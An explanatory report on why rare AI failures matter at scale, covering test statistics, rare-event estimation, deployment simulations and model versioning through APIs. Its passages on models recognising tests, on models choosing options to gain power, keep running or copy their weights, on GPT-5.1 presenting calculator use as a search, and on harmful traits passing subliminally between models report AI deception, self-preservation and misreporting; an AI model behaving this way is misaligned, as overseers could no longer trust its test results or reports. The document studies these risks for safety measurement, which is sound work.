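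Google made more than a dozen technical changes, such as limiting the use of satire and forum posts and showing fewer summaries for some health questions. It also reported that the summaries had broken its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. But an answer can be false without breaking a policy, and a count of unique queries doesn't show how many people saw each bad answer.

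Google kept expanding AI Overviews despite the errors, taking them beyond the United States in August 2024. On 28 October, five and a half months after the launch, Venkatachary (2024) announced in *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world* that the latest expansion would bring them to more than a billion people a month. ChatGPT took more than three and a half years to get close to a billion weekly users, as TNW reported in July 2026. AI Overviews had over 2 billion monthly users by July 2025, according to Google's *Q2 earnings call*, and over 2.5 billion by May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. AI Mode, which lets people search by conversation, passed a billion in its first year.

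These counts measure more passive use than ChatGPT's user counts do, since they may include people who scroll past a summary, while ChatGPT's users have to open the service and type something. But people who never chose to use AI may be less prepared for its mistakes. Avoiding the summaries also takes some effort, and PC Gamer's reporter had installed a browser extension to hide them.

### Release to selected users

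A developer can also limit a model to people or organisations it has approved. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). About two months later, it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in a similar way. University laboratories in the United States can apply for free ChatGPT accounts but need separate approval to use Rosalind.

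This method keeps exposure lowest, and it gives defenders time to prepare for a model that criminals could misuse. It is less useful for finding flaws that affect the general public. Security engineers are unlikely to ask a model whether to leave a partner or stop taking a medicine, so they could use it for months without discovering a flaw in its answers to such questions.

### How much user growth adds during an incident

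Because a new version reaches existing users so quickly, growth in the number of users adds little to the harm from a short incident. ChatGPT's weekly users increased by 125% in the year to February 2026, or about 7% a month. From December 2024, when it had 300 million weekly users, to February 2026, average growth was about 8% a month. At either rate, the number of users grows by about 1% in four days.

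The table shows the same calculation for other periods. The Gemini figures are for monthly users and come from Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The figures for early 2023 are Similarweb's estimates of visits.

| Service and period | Growth | Growth in four days |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2025 to February 2026 | 400 million to 900 million | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT, about two months in 2026 | 1 billion to 1.2 billion | 1.2% |
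| Gemini app, year to October 2026 | about 650 million to 1 billion | 0.5% |
| ChatGPT, around January 2023 | 3.4% a day | 14% |

The effect on total harm is even smaller, because new users arrive gradually and most use the flawed version for only part of the four days. At ChatGPT's growth rate in the year to February 2026, the 10,000 failures in the earlier example would become about 10,045. Leaving the flaw in place for one more day would add about 2,500. Even over 34 days, growth would increase the total by only about 4%. Existing users also send more messages over time, but a 50% rise over six months, which OpenAI found among new accounts, amounts to less than 1% in four days.

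The speed of adoption matters mainly because it determines how many people already use a product when an incident begins. A flaw released in February 2026 would have affected more than twice as many people from its first day as the same flaw released a year earlier. Fast growth also gives a developer little time to learn how people use its product. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year before, and that its safety work had not focused on this. Three months later, Altman seems to have been surprised by how attached users were to GPT-4o. The maker of a product that took twenty years to reach the same audience would have had more chances to discover such habits while fewer people were at risk.

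Growth matters much more for a new product that starts with no users. Suppose an app gains 20 million users a day, the average rate of sign-ups for Threads in its first five days. Each user sends 3.6 messages a day, and one message in a million causes a failure. While the flaw remains unfixed, total failures increase with the square of the time, so the app would cause about 580 failures in four days and about 2,300 in eight.

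## How rare failures become common at large scale

The estimates of harm so far assumed that a flaw causes one harmful answer per million messages. A developer would struggle to measure such a rate before release, because an ordinary-sized test will almost certainly contain no failures. But in a service that receives 29,000 messages a second, the same flaw will probably cause its first harmful answer within a minute.

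### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model fails at random in a share *p* of its answers. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A long run of passes is unlikely if *p* is large, so a clean test rules out high failure rates but not low ones. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would give a clean result only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a simple approximation:

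**highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ number of tests without a failure**

This is known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a model passes 1,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 7.5 million failures a day at 2.5 billion messages a day. A developer would need three million tests without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million, and 7.5 billion, or three days of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, to show that the model would fail less than once a day. One failure among the tests raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

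By the same formula, the chance of at least one failure in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table uses ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic to show how long each number of messages takes to arrive.

| Messages | Time in ChatGPT | Chance of a failure at one per million | Chance of a failure at one per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 seconds | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 3.5 seconds | 9.5% | 0.01% |
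| 1 million | 35 seconds | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 58 minutes | nearly 100% | 9.5% |
| 2.5 billion | 1 day | nearly 100% | 92% |

A trial on live users provides far more data than a laboratory test. If OpenAI gave a new version to 1% of users, that version would answer about 25 million messages a day. A day without a failure would bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to about 0.12 per million, which would still allow up to about 300 failures a day after a full release. But someone would have to check all 25 million answers, which in practice means using another program that makes its own mistakes.

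### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group would contain about 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each, with some people in more than one group.

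These figures measure how many users were in distress, not how often the model responded badly. Many people in any large population have such symptoms, and ChatGPT may have answered most of these users well. But the figures show how many chances a flaw would have to do serious harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, which is 1.25 million messages a day if users send 2.5 billion.

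OpenAI did not publish the share of these messages that ChatGPT answered badly. It reported only that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject, compared with the version of 15 August. That reduction is consistent with very different numbers of bad answers. If the earlier version had answered 1% of the 1.25 million daily messages badly, a 65% reduction would have lowered the number from 12,500 a day to about 4,400. At 10%, it would have fallen from 125,000 to about 44,000.

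The company also reported scores on tests it had deliberately filled with difficult conversations. The table shows these scores as failure rates and compares the improvement with OpenAI's estimate of the improvement in real traffic.

| Subject | Failures on hard tests, before and after | Fall on hard tests | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
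| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI warned that the error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The relative improvement may not carry over to ordinary traffic either, since the comparison shows that the tests overstated it for two of the three subjects. It is also uncertain what counts as a failure, because clinicians who rated the same answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

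### Why rare cases are hard to count

OpenAI compares its search for these conversations to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The effect is large at the rates OpenAI reported. In a million messages, 100 (0.01%) would show signs of psychosis or mania. If a program found 90 of them but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the other messages, it would flag about 1,090 messages, of which about 1,000 would be false alarms. If its error rate on ordinary messages doubled to two in 1,000, the number of flags would nearly double, even though the users had not changed. OpenAI could make the program stricter, but it would then miss more real cases. The company chose to accept some false positives, and it said its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

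Bad answers are rarer still. If the model answered one in 100 of these messages badly, the million would contain only one bad answer, and a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 flagged conversations to find it. So a developer with billions of stored messages may still not know how often its model fails.

### Forecasting from the worst test queries

A small test can reveal more if it measures how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Because a model's answers vary at random, a query the model refuses once might get dangerous instructions on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability.

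Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. The more queries a model receives, the worse the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues forecast this growth in three steps:

1. They measure the elicitation probability of each query in a test set of, say, 1,000, and convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*).
2. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. They fit one.
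3. They extend the line to the share they need, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score they find there back into a probability.

With this score, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the worst probability by the same proportion. In an invented example, the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in 100 million (10^−8), and the top 0.1% have at least one in a million (10^−6). The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6. It falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 4.5 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 3.4 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore produce the behaviour about once in 2,400 attempts. For the worst of a billion, the forecast would be about once in 12.

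To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models before and after safety training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mostly on typical queries. Underestimates matter most because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

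When the forecasts missed, they could miss by a lot. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, against 250 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one dangerous answer when the model answers each query once. This is the formula from the start of this section with a different *p* for each query:

**chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)**

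They found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed. Here the average error with 1,000 test queries was equivalent to a factor of 20.

The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had asked for. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in areas such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power, keep it running or copy its weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an option were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the test set had made the bad option the more likely choice, which are the questions where a forecast would be most useful. A model may also choose differently in a quiz than when it can act.

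The largest of these tests of the worst query used 90,000 queries, and ChatGPT received about 28,000 times as many messages a day in mid-2025. For the chance of at least one failure, Jones and colleagues went up to 500,000 queries, but they drew these repeatedly from the same 100,000, so the larger set could not contain a worse query than the original. They argue that extending the line to billions of queries takes only a little more extrapolation, because it is plotted on a logarithmic scale. They may be right, but the line is fitted to ten points, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight over another four orders of magnitude.

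### Faster ways to measure small probabilities

For the first step, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence of dangerous instructions in most of their tests, because asking a model the same question many thousands of times takes a lot of compute. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In several studies published in 2026, researchers look for ways to measure the probability of any harmful answer, or of some other rare output, with less compute.

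In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how many failures a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely wording, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

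To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal calculations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more readily, then corrected for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as only a thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to give about the same estimates. It could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of finding even one failure in that many. But they checked their results against samples of 10,000 answers, which are too small to confirm the much lower probabilities they also report, some as low as five in a trillion.

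*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. The program starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to compare them. It makes extra copies of the unfinished answers that seem likely to end harmfully and drops some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the final estimate is correct on average. Because all the text comes from the original model, a developer can reuse it if the definition of harm later becomes broader.

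In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text about 12 times per million attempts. With 14,336 samples per run, the best versions of the method came within 1% to 4% of that rate when their estimates were averaged over 40 runs. The spread between runs was larger than the estimate itself, so a developer who ran the method once could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The reference rate was also uncertain, because it came from about a million ordinary samples, only 13 of which were toxic. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, where failures were much more common, the errors in three categories were between 14% and 26%.

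Parulekar and Liu (2026) study even smaller probabilities, from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They use multilevel splitting, which breaks a very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion could be split into nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The program keeps the cases that pass each step, makes varied copies of them and measures how many pass the next. Parulekar and Liu applied this method to a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to estimate how often random input would make the model choose a particular next word or piece of a word.

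Each estimate took about 408 seconds on a model with two layers, compared with just over one second for a rival method that tends to overestimate. In a check on 12 targets from the hardest type of input, one estimate was at least a thousand times below the true value. When Parulekar and Liu instead assumed that activations followed a normal distribution, which makes extreme values rarer, 11 of the 12 estimates were that low. They suggest that a method that tends to overestimate may be better for judging catastrophic risks, where a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger.

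Even the true values were hard to obtain. The researchers who built the benchmark ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, more than the number of daily ChatGPT messages in mid-2025. A one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times, so the estimate of its probability would have a relative standard error of nearly 50%.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied a harmless failure in which a model trained on simple children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They repeatedly made small changes to stories, favouring those that made the text less readable, then corrected for this bias to estimate how often the model would write such stories. The estimates for the rarest stories were probably right to within a factor of ten. The work required about a billion tokens, which Google's Gemini processes in a few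 seconds, so a large company could run this analysis for at least some prompts. Many of the least readable stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned some of these a fairly high probability. The developer could catch many of them by counting repetitions, but would be unlikely to think of this check after reading ordinary output.

All four studies used small models with public weights. Importance sampling, weighted ensembles and multilevel splitting, as these researchers used them, require access to a model's internal calculations, so outsiders can't apply them to ChatGPT or Claude without the developer's help. The method of Dorman and colleagues is an exception because it needs only the model's answers.

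### Test prompts and real users

A precise estimate of how often a model fails on one prompt may be a poor guide to how often it will fail in use. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering the original wording harmfully, and a 19% chance with the most dangerous rewrite. A developer who tested only the original wording would conclude that the model was safe on this subject.

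People who want a harmful answer will also keep trying. If each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, someone who automates 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release resemble those in the test, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their approach to the model.

OpenAI has tried to solve part of this problem by testing new models on old conversations. Its researchers remove the old model's answers from real conversations, have the new model write replacements, and count how often each kind of misbehaviour appears. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they tried this on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at any post-release data.

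The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were about tenfold. These forecasts were much more accurate than those of Jones and colleagues, but they concerned much more common failures. If 1.3 million conversations contained no failure of some kind, the true rate of that failure could still be as high as 2.3 per million by the rule of three.

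OpenAI's own account, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, focuses on the types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of difficult prompts, which is little better than chance. In eight of 11 cases with large changes, the simulation also did better than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one, according to the technical paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Its advantage over that assumption was less clear across all types of misbehaviour, since most rates hardly changed.

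The simulation can also find faults nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator and presented this as a search, and an automated review of the simulated answers would have caught this before release. But old conversations can't show what people will ask once a more capable model leads them to try new things. They are also harder to replay when the model uses tools, because the simulation has to generate the responses of websites and programs.

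### Failures that cluster

The rule of three assumes that failures are scattered at random, but they tend to occur together. Suppose a model makes mistakes about only one medicine. Questions about it make up one message in 100,000, and the model gets one in ten of them wrong. The overall rate is still one failure per million messages. A random sample of 1,000 messages would have a 1% chance of including a question about the medicine. A tester who suspected the problem and asked 30 questions about the medicine would have a 96% chance of finding a mistake.

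Targeted tests are therefore a much more efficient way to find a flaw, if someone thinks to test the right subject. They can't show how often the flaw will appear after release, because that also depends on how many people raise the subject. A developer needs both kinds of test. OpenAI's hard tests on mental health are targeted.

A clean result is also weaker evidence when many of the prompts are similar. A set of 1,000 prompts may consist of 20 questions, each in 50 different wordings. If the wording made no difference, the set would be worth only 20 independent tests, and the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 15% instead of 0.3%. Wording does matter, so such a set is worth somewhere between 20 and 1,000 independent tests.

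### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with users, but many models can now distinguish between the two. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the model correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but revealed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening.

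Recognising a test may not change a model's behaviour, but OpenAI says it has already affected the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. In the worst case, a model would never misbehave in a test it recognised. With a recognition rate of 80%, 1,000 clean tests would then count as only 200, and by the rule of three, the failure rate could be as high as 1.5%. If recognition rose from 72% to 80% between two versions, the measured failure rate would also fall by 29%, even if the new version behaved no better with users. More tests of the same kind would not correct either error.

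The problem is probably small for ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong drug dose, which a model makes whether or not it recognises a test. It is more serious for deception and attempts to escape control, where a model might have a reason to behave well while people are watching. OpenAI's simulation helps because the model receives what looks like an ordinary user request. In the company's study, models suspected a test about as often in the simulation as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

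## How a flaw passes through APIs into other software

Before a release, a provider can test the model and its own products, but not the many programs that other companies have built on the model, each with its own instructions, documents and code. An update that makes the model slightly more talkative may please chatbot users but break a program that expects a one-word answer.

### The path of a request

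Suppose a customer of an online furniture shop types "Where is my order?" into a help window. Several pieces of software handle the question:

1. The shop's application looks up the order and adds its details to the question, along with instructions such as "never promise a refund".
2. A framework or gateway, such as LangChain or OpenRouter, puts the request into the form that the provider expects. It may also choose between models, or try another one if the first doesn't respond.
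3. A cloud company may resell access to the model. Amazon's Bedrock service offers Claude models and, since 1 June 2026, OpenAI's as well, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.
4. The serving system finds the weights that belong to the model name in the request, checks the text with safety filters and sends it to a chip.
5. The model writes an answer. The application shows it to the customer or acts on it, for example by opening a claim for a lost parcel.

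The shop controls its own application and chooses its gateway and reseller. The provider can change the last two steps while the shop's code stays the same, either by pointing the model name to new weights or by changing the system that serves the existing ones. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a full model name never change, but the company may update the software that directs requests, the safety filters and the way the system picks words, which occasionally causes small differences in behaviour. The three serving bugs of 2025 also reached applications without a change of model name.

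OpenAI had a similar problem in September 2026, when a fault in the software that prepares images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made both models worse at understanding pictures, including the screenshots they need to operate a computer. OpenAI fixed it on 25 September, three days after releasing the models to developers, and the fix reached applications without any work by their owners. But it did not correct earlier results, so OpenAI advised developers to rerun their tests and retry any work the fault had affected.

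A developer who hears that a version is faulty may also have trouble finding where their code uses it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one name on Anthropic's API, a longer one on Bedrock and a third on Google Cloud, and a gateway may use yet another. A search for one name could miss the others.

### Aliases and pinned snapshots

A developer chooses a model by writing its name in the application's code or settings. Each of these two lines asks for GPT-4o:

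```
model = "gpt-4o"               # alias: the provider can move it to a newer version
model = "gpt-4o-2024-11-20"    # pinned snapshot: always the version of 20 November 2024
```

When a provider moves an alias to a flawed version, every application that uses the alias receives the flaw at once, and receives the fix just as quickly when the provider moves the alias again. A pinned snapshot protects an application from flaws in newer weights but keeps its own flaws, even after the provider has corrected them in a later version. It also stops working on its retirement date, which for the snapshot above is 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI. Neither an alias nor a pinned snapshot protects an application from a fault in the serving system.

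Providers don't always move an alias on the day they release a new version. OpenAI released new versions of several audio models on 15 December 2025 and moved the aliases to them on 13 January 2026, while keeping the old snapshots available. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a release, according to its *Models overview*. During the delay, developers who choose the new version by its full name may discover a flaw before it reaches developers who use the alias.

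OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" gives less protection because it follows the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced the alias in May 2026 and had updated it five times by 24 November. On 28 May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API together, so a flaw like the flattery of April 2025 could reach chatbot users and other companies' software on the same day. OpenAI recommends this alias for trying out improvements and a different model for products in regular use.

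The form of a model's name can mislead developers about which version they are using. Anthropic changed its naming system with the Claude 4.6 models, and Google sometimes redirects requests for one version to another.

| Name in the code | What the application receives |
|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | The newest dated snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | One fixed snapshot, although the name has no date |
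| gemini-flash-latest | Gemini 3 Flash Preview from 21 January 2026, then Gemini 3.5 Flash from 19 May |
| gemini-3.7-flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026 |

Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash only eight weeks before Google began sending those requests to the newer model. A developer who had tested and chosen that version in August was using a different one by October. Redirecting the requests did keep the application working, whereas shutting the model down would have made every request fail until the developer changed the model name.

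An alias doesn't always prevent such a failure, because providers retire aliases too. OpenAI will shut down both "gpt-5" and its dated snapshot on 11 December 2026. Even names containing "latest" can expire. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on 8 May 2026 that it would retire "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" and "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" on 10 August.

### How common unpinned names are

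*LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) examined the Python code of 692 open-source projects for calls to a model through an alias or another name without a fixed version. It found 15,100 such calls, spread across 381 projects (55%). The detection program reads each file separately, so it can miss a version set in another file. In a sample that people had checked by hand, the program flagged 97 cases, 84 of them correctly, and missed 14 others, so its total was close to the true count of 98.

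An earlier study, *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025), found unpinned calls in 72 of 200 projects, or 36%. The increase since then may reflect changes in the group's methods rather than less careful developers. Between the studies, the group extended its detection program and changed how it chose projects. For most of the later sample, it accepted projects with as few as three GitHub stars, whereas half of the earlier sample had more than 20.

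The 55% is a share of projects and could be very different from the share of traffic. A student's experiment counts as much as a service with a million customers, and one unpinned call in a test file is enough to put a project in the 55%. The sample also leaves out private company code and programs in other languages. Suppose ten of 1,000 applications send 90% of all requests and pin their versions, while 550 of the other 990 use an alias. If those 990 all send the same number of requests, unpinned applications account for only 5.6% of the total. If the ten large applications used an alias instead, the share would be over 90%.

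Naming rules add another uncertainty. A program that looks for dates in model names could count "claude-sonnet-4-6" as unpinned even though Anthropic has fixed its weights. It could also count a Google model as pinned shortly before Google redirects its requests.

### How developers respond to retirements

When a provider retires a model, developers who use it have to replace it, and many do so late. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a project's code) that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim collected 22,555 commits from 2024 to September 2026 and matched 5,139 to an official retirement. The timing results use the 3,933 that concerned models or services already shut down.

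Two researchers read a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. Many of the rest updated a list of available models. After correcting for this, Kim estimated that developers made 82% of genuine migrations after the shutdown date. The median commit came 39 days after shutdown, although the provider had announced the retirement months before.

The researchers classified only 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product, although Kim describes the late migrations as coming after the application had started to fail. Another 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Some projects were probably not in active use, and some developers may have left the failure out of their messages. The figures suggest that about a third of all genuine migrations were late repairs. The data exclude projects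 whose owners never replaced the model, so they could miss some of the longest failures.

Longer notice seems to help, although across the 13 retirements with known notice periods, its link with lateness was only moderately strong and could be due to chance (a correlation of −0.53, *p* = 0.06). Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89% of migrations from its models were late. The corrected figure for OpenAI as a whole was 66%. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, on 26 August 2026, and 13% of migrations were late. But moving away from that service meant rewriting part of the application, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead. OpenAI gave six months' notice for an early vision model, GPT-4 Vision Preview, and 97% of the matched commits were still late.

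When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, it published the earliest date it might shut the model down. In March 2026, it moved the actual shutdown from 31 March to 1 June. Developers replaced the model at a nearly constant rate of 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July, with no rush before or after the shutdown. By contrast, developers made 25 times the usual number of fixes in the week after each of three Anthropic shutdowns.

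The migrations were usually small, with a median of two changed files and 14 added lines. But in 94% of them, developers had to edit the source code because they had written the model name directly into it, and in 26% they had to change the name in three or more files. Email notices can also fail to reach the right person. Some developers learned of a retirement from an error message because the email had gone to a contractor's account. Programs can now look up models' shutdown dates through OpenAI's API, so an application could warn its owner automatically.

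Popular projects were no better prepared than obscure ones, and earlier experience did not help. Among 85 projects that had been through more than one retirement, 73% of first migrations were late, as were 73% of later ones. Few projects had a gateway. Having one made the change smaller than other substantial rewrites but no more timely, since 70% of the projects that already had one still moved late. A gateway can keep an application running by switching to another provider, though models from different providers may make similar errors.

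### Failures that look like answers

When a provider shuts down a model, requests for it normally return an error. In 14 of the 180 genuine migrations that the two researchers examined (8%), users or owners could have missed the failure because the application hid it. Developers often write code that catches errors so that one failed request doesn't stop the whole program. After a retirement, that code turned every error into an apologetic chat message, an empty result or a sample answer from the application's demonstration mode. One dog breed identification program called every dog a golden retriever. Another application's AI analysis failed silently for weeks after Google retired Gemini 2.0 Flash.

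Such a failure can do more harm than an outage. If a tool that screens messages for threats returns "no result" whenever the model is missing, and the program treats this as "no threat", every message gets through. The provider's records would show the errors, but only the application's owner could know how the application handled them.

### Fine-tuned and distilled models

A company can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own examples, such as thousands of past replies to customers. The new version keeps most of the original's behaviour, including any flaw that the examples don't correct. If the provider later repairs the original, the company's version doesn't change, because its weights come from the unrepaired model. To get the repair, the company has to fine-tune the repaired model and test the result again.

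Replacing a fine-tuned model is becoming harder at OpenAI. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned version on the same date as the model it came from. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service system. Eight days later, OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which it had offered for fine-tuning. A company that depends on a customised version will have to reproduce its behaviour by giving instructions to a newer model, arrange something directly with OpenAI or change provider.

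Fine-tuned applications took the most work to move in Kim's data. They changed a median of 14 files and added 693 lines, compared with two files and six lines for applications that only sent prompts to a standard model. These figures are rough because only 62 commits involved fine-tuned applications. In the smaller set of migrations checked by hand, the heavier kinds of application needed between 224 and 411 lines.

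Distillation also passes on behaviour. A developer has a large model, the teacher, produce many answers, then trains a smaller model, the student, on them. OpenAI used distillation to make GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, a cheaper voice model. If the teacher tends to invent sources, the student will learn from answers that contain them. Withdrawing the teacher doesn't change the student, and a business that uses the student may not know which model produced the student's training data.

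Removing bad answers from the training data may not stop a flaw passing from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students also picked up harmful behaviour from a harmful teacher, even after the researchers had filtered the numbers. The owl preference generally didn't pass between models built on different base models, so the effect mainly threatens families of models from one developer.

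### What changes when the version changes

Developers worried about silent changes well before the recent wave of retirements. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two dated snapshots of GPT-4, from March and June 2023, and found that the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. A developer who had pinned the March snapshot would have kept its behaviour, while one who used the alias received the new behaviour when OpenAI moved the alias to the June snapshot. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites this as a change "without any version change", although the two snapshots were different versions.

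Critics, including Narayanan and Kapoor, objected to how Chen and colleagues measured code quality. The June version of GPT-4 often put formatting marks around its code so that a chat window would display it neatly. Those marks stopped the code from running directly, and the test counted this as a failure without checking whether the code inside was correct. The drop in scores therefore didn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. But the measure was reasonable for programs that ran the model's answers automatically, because the marks would have stopped them from working.

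Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found a similar effect in newer models. They put 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, for a total of 135,000 requests. On an instruction-following test, the score fell by 3.9 percentage points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points under looser scoring, which ignores small differences in format. Software that needed an exact format would have failed more often, even though a person reading the answers might have noticed no decline.

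Average scores also didn't show gains and losses on individual questions. Xu and Wu counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if its chance of answering correctly was at least 20 percentage points lower and random variation was unlikely to explain the drop. On hard mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 overall but was reliably worse on 6% of the questions. On following instructions, it scored 1.9 points higher but was reliably worse on 8.3%. An application that relied on the abilities tested by those questions would have worked less well after the upgrade, even though the average score rose.

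These shares are probably higher than they would be for easy, routine tasks. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models often got right in some attempts and wrong in others, because a question that every version always answers correctly can't reveal a change. Their results still show why a developer can't rely on the provider's published scores when deciding whether to upgrade.

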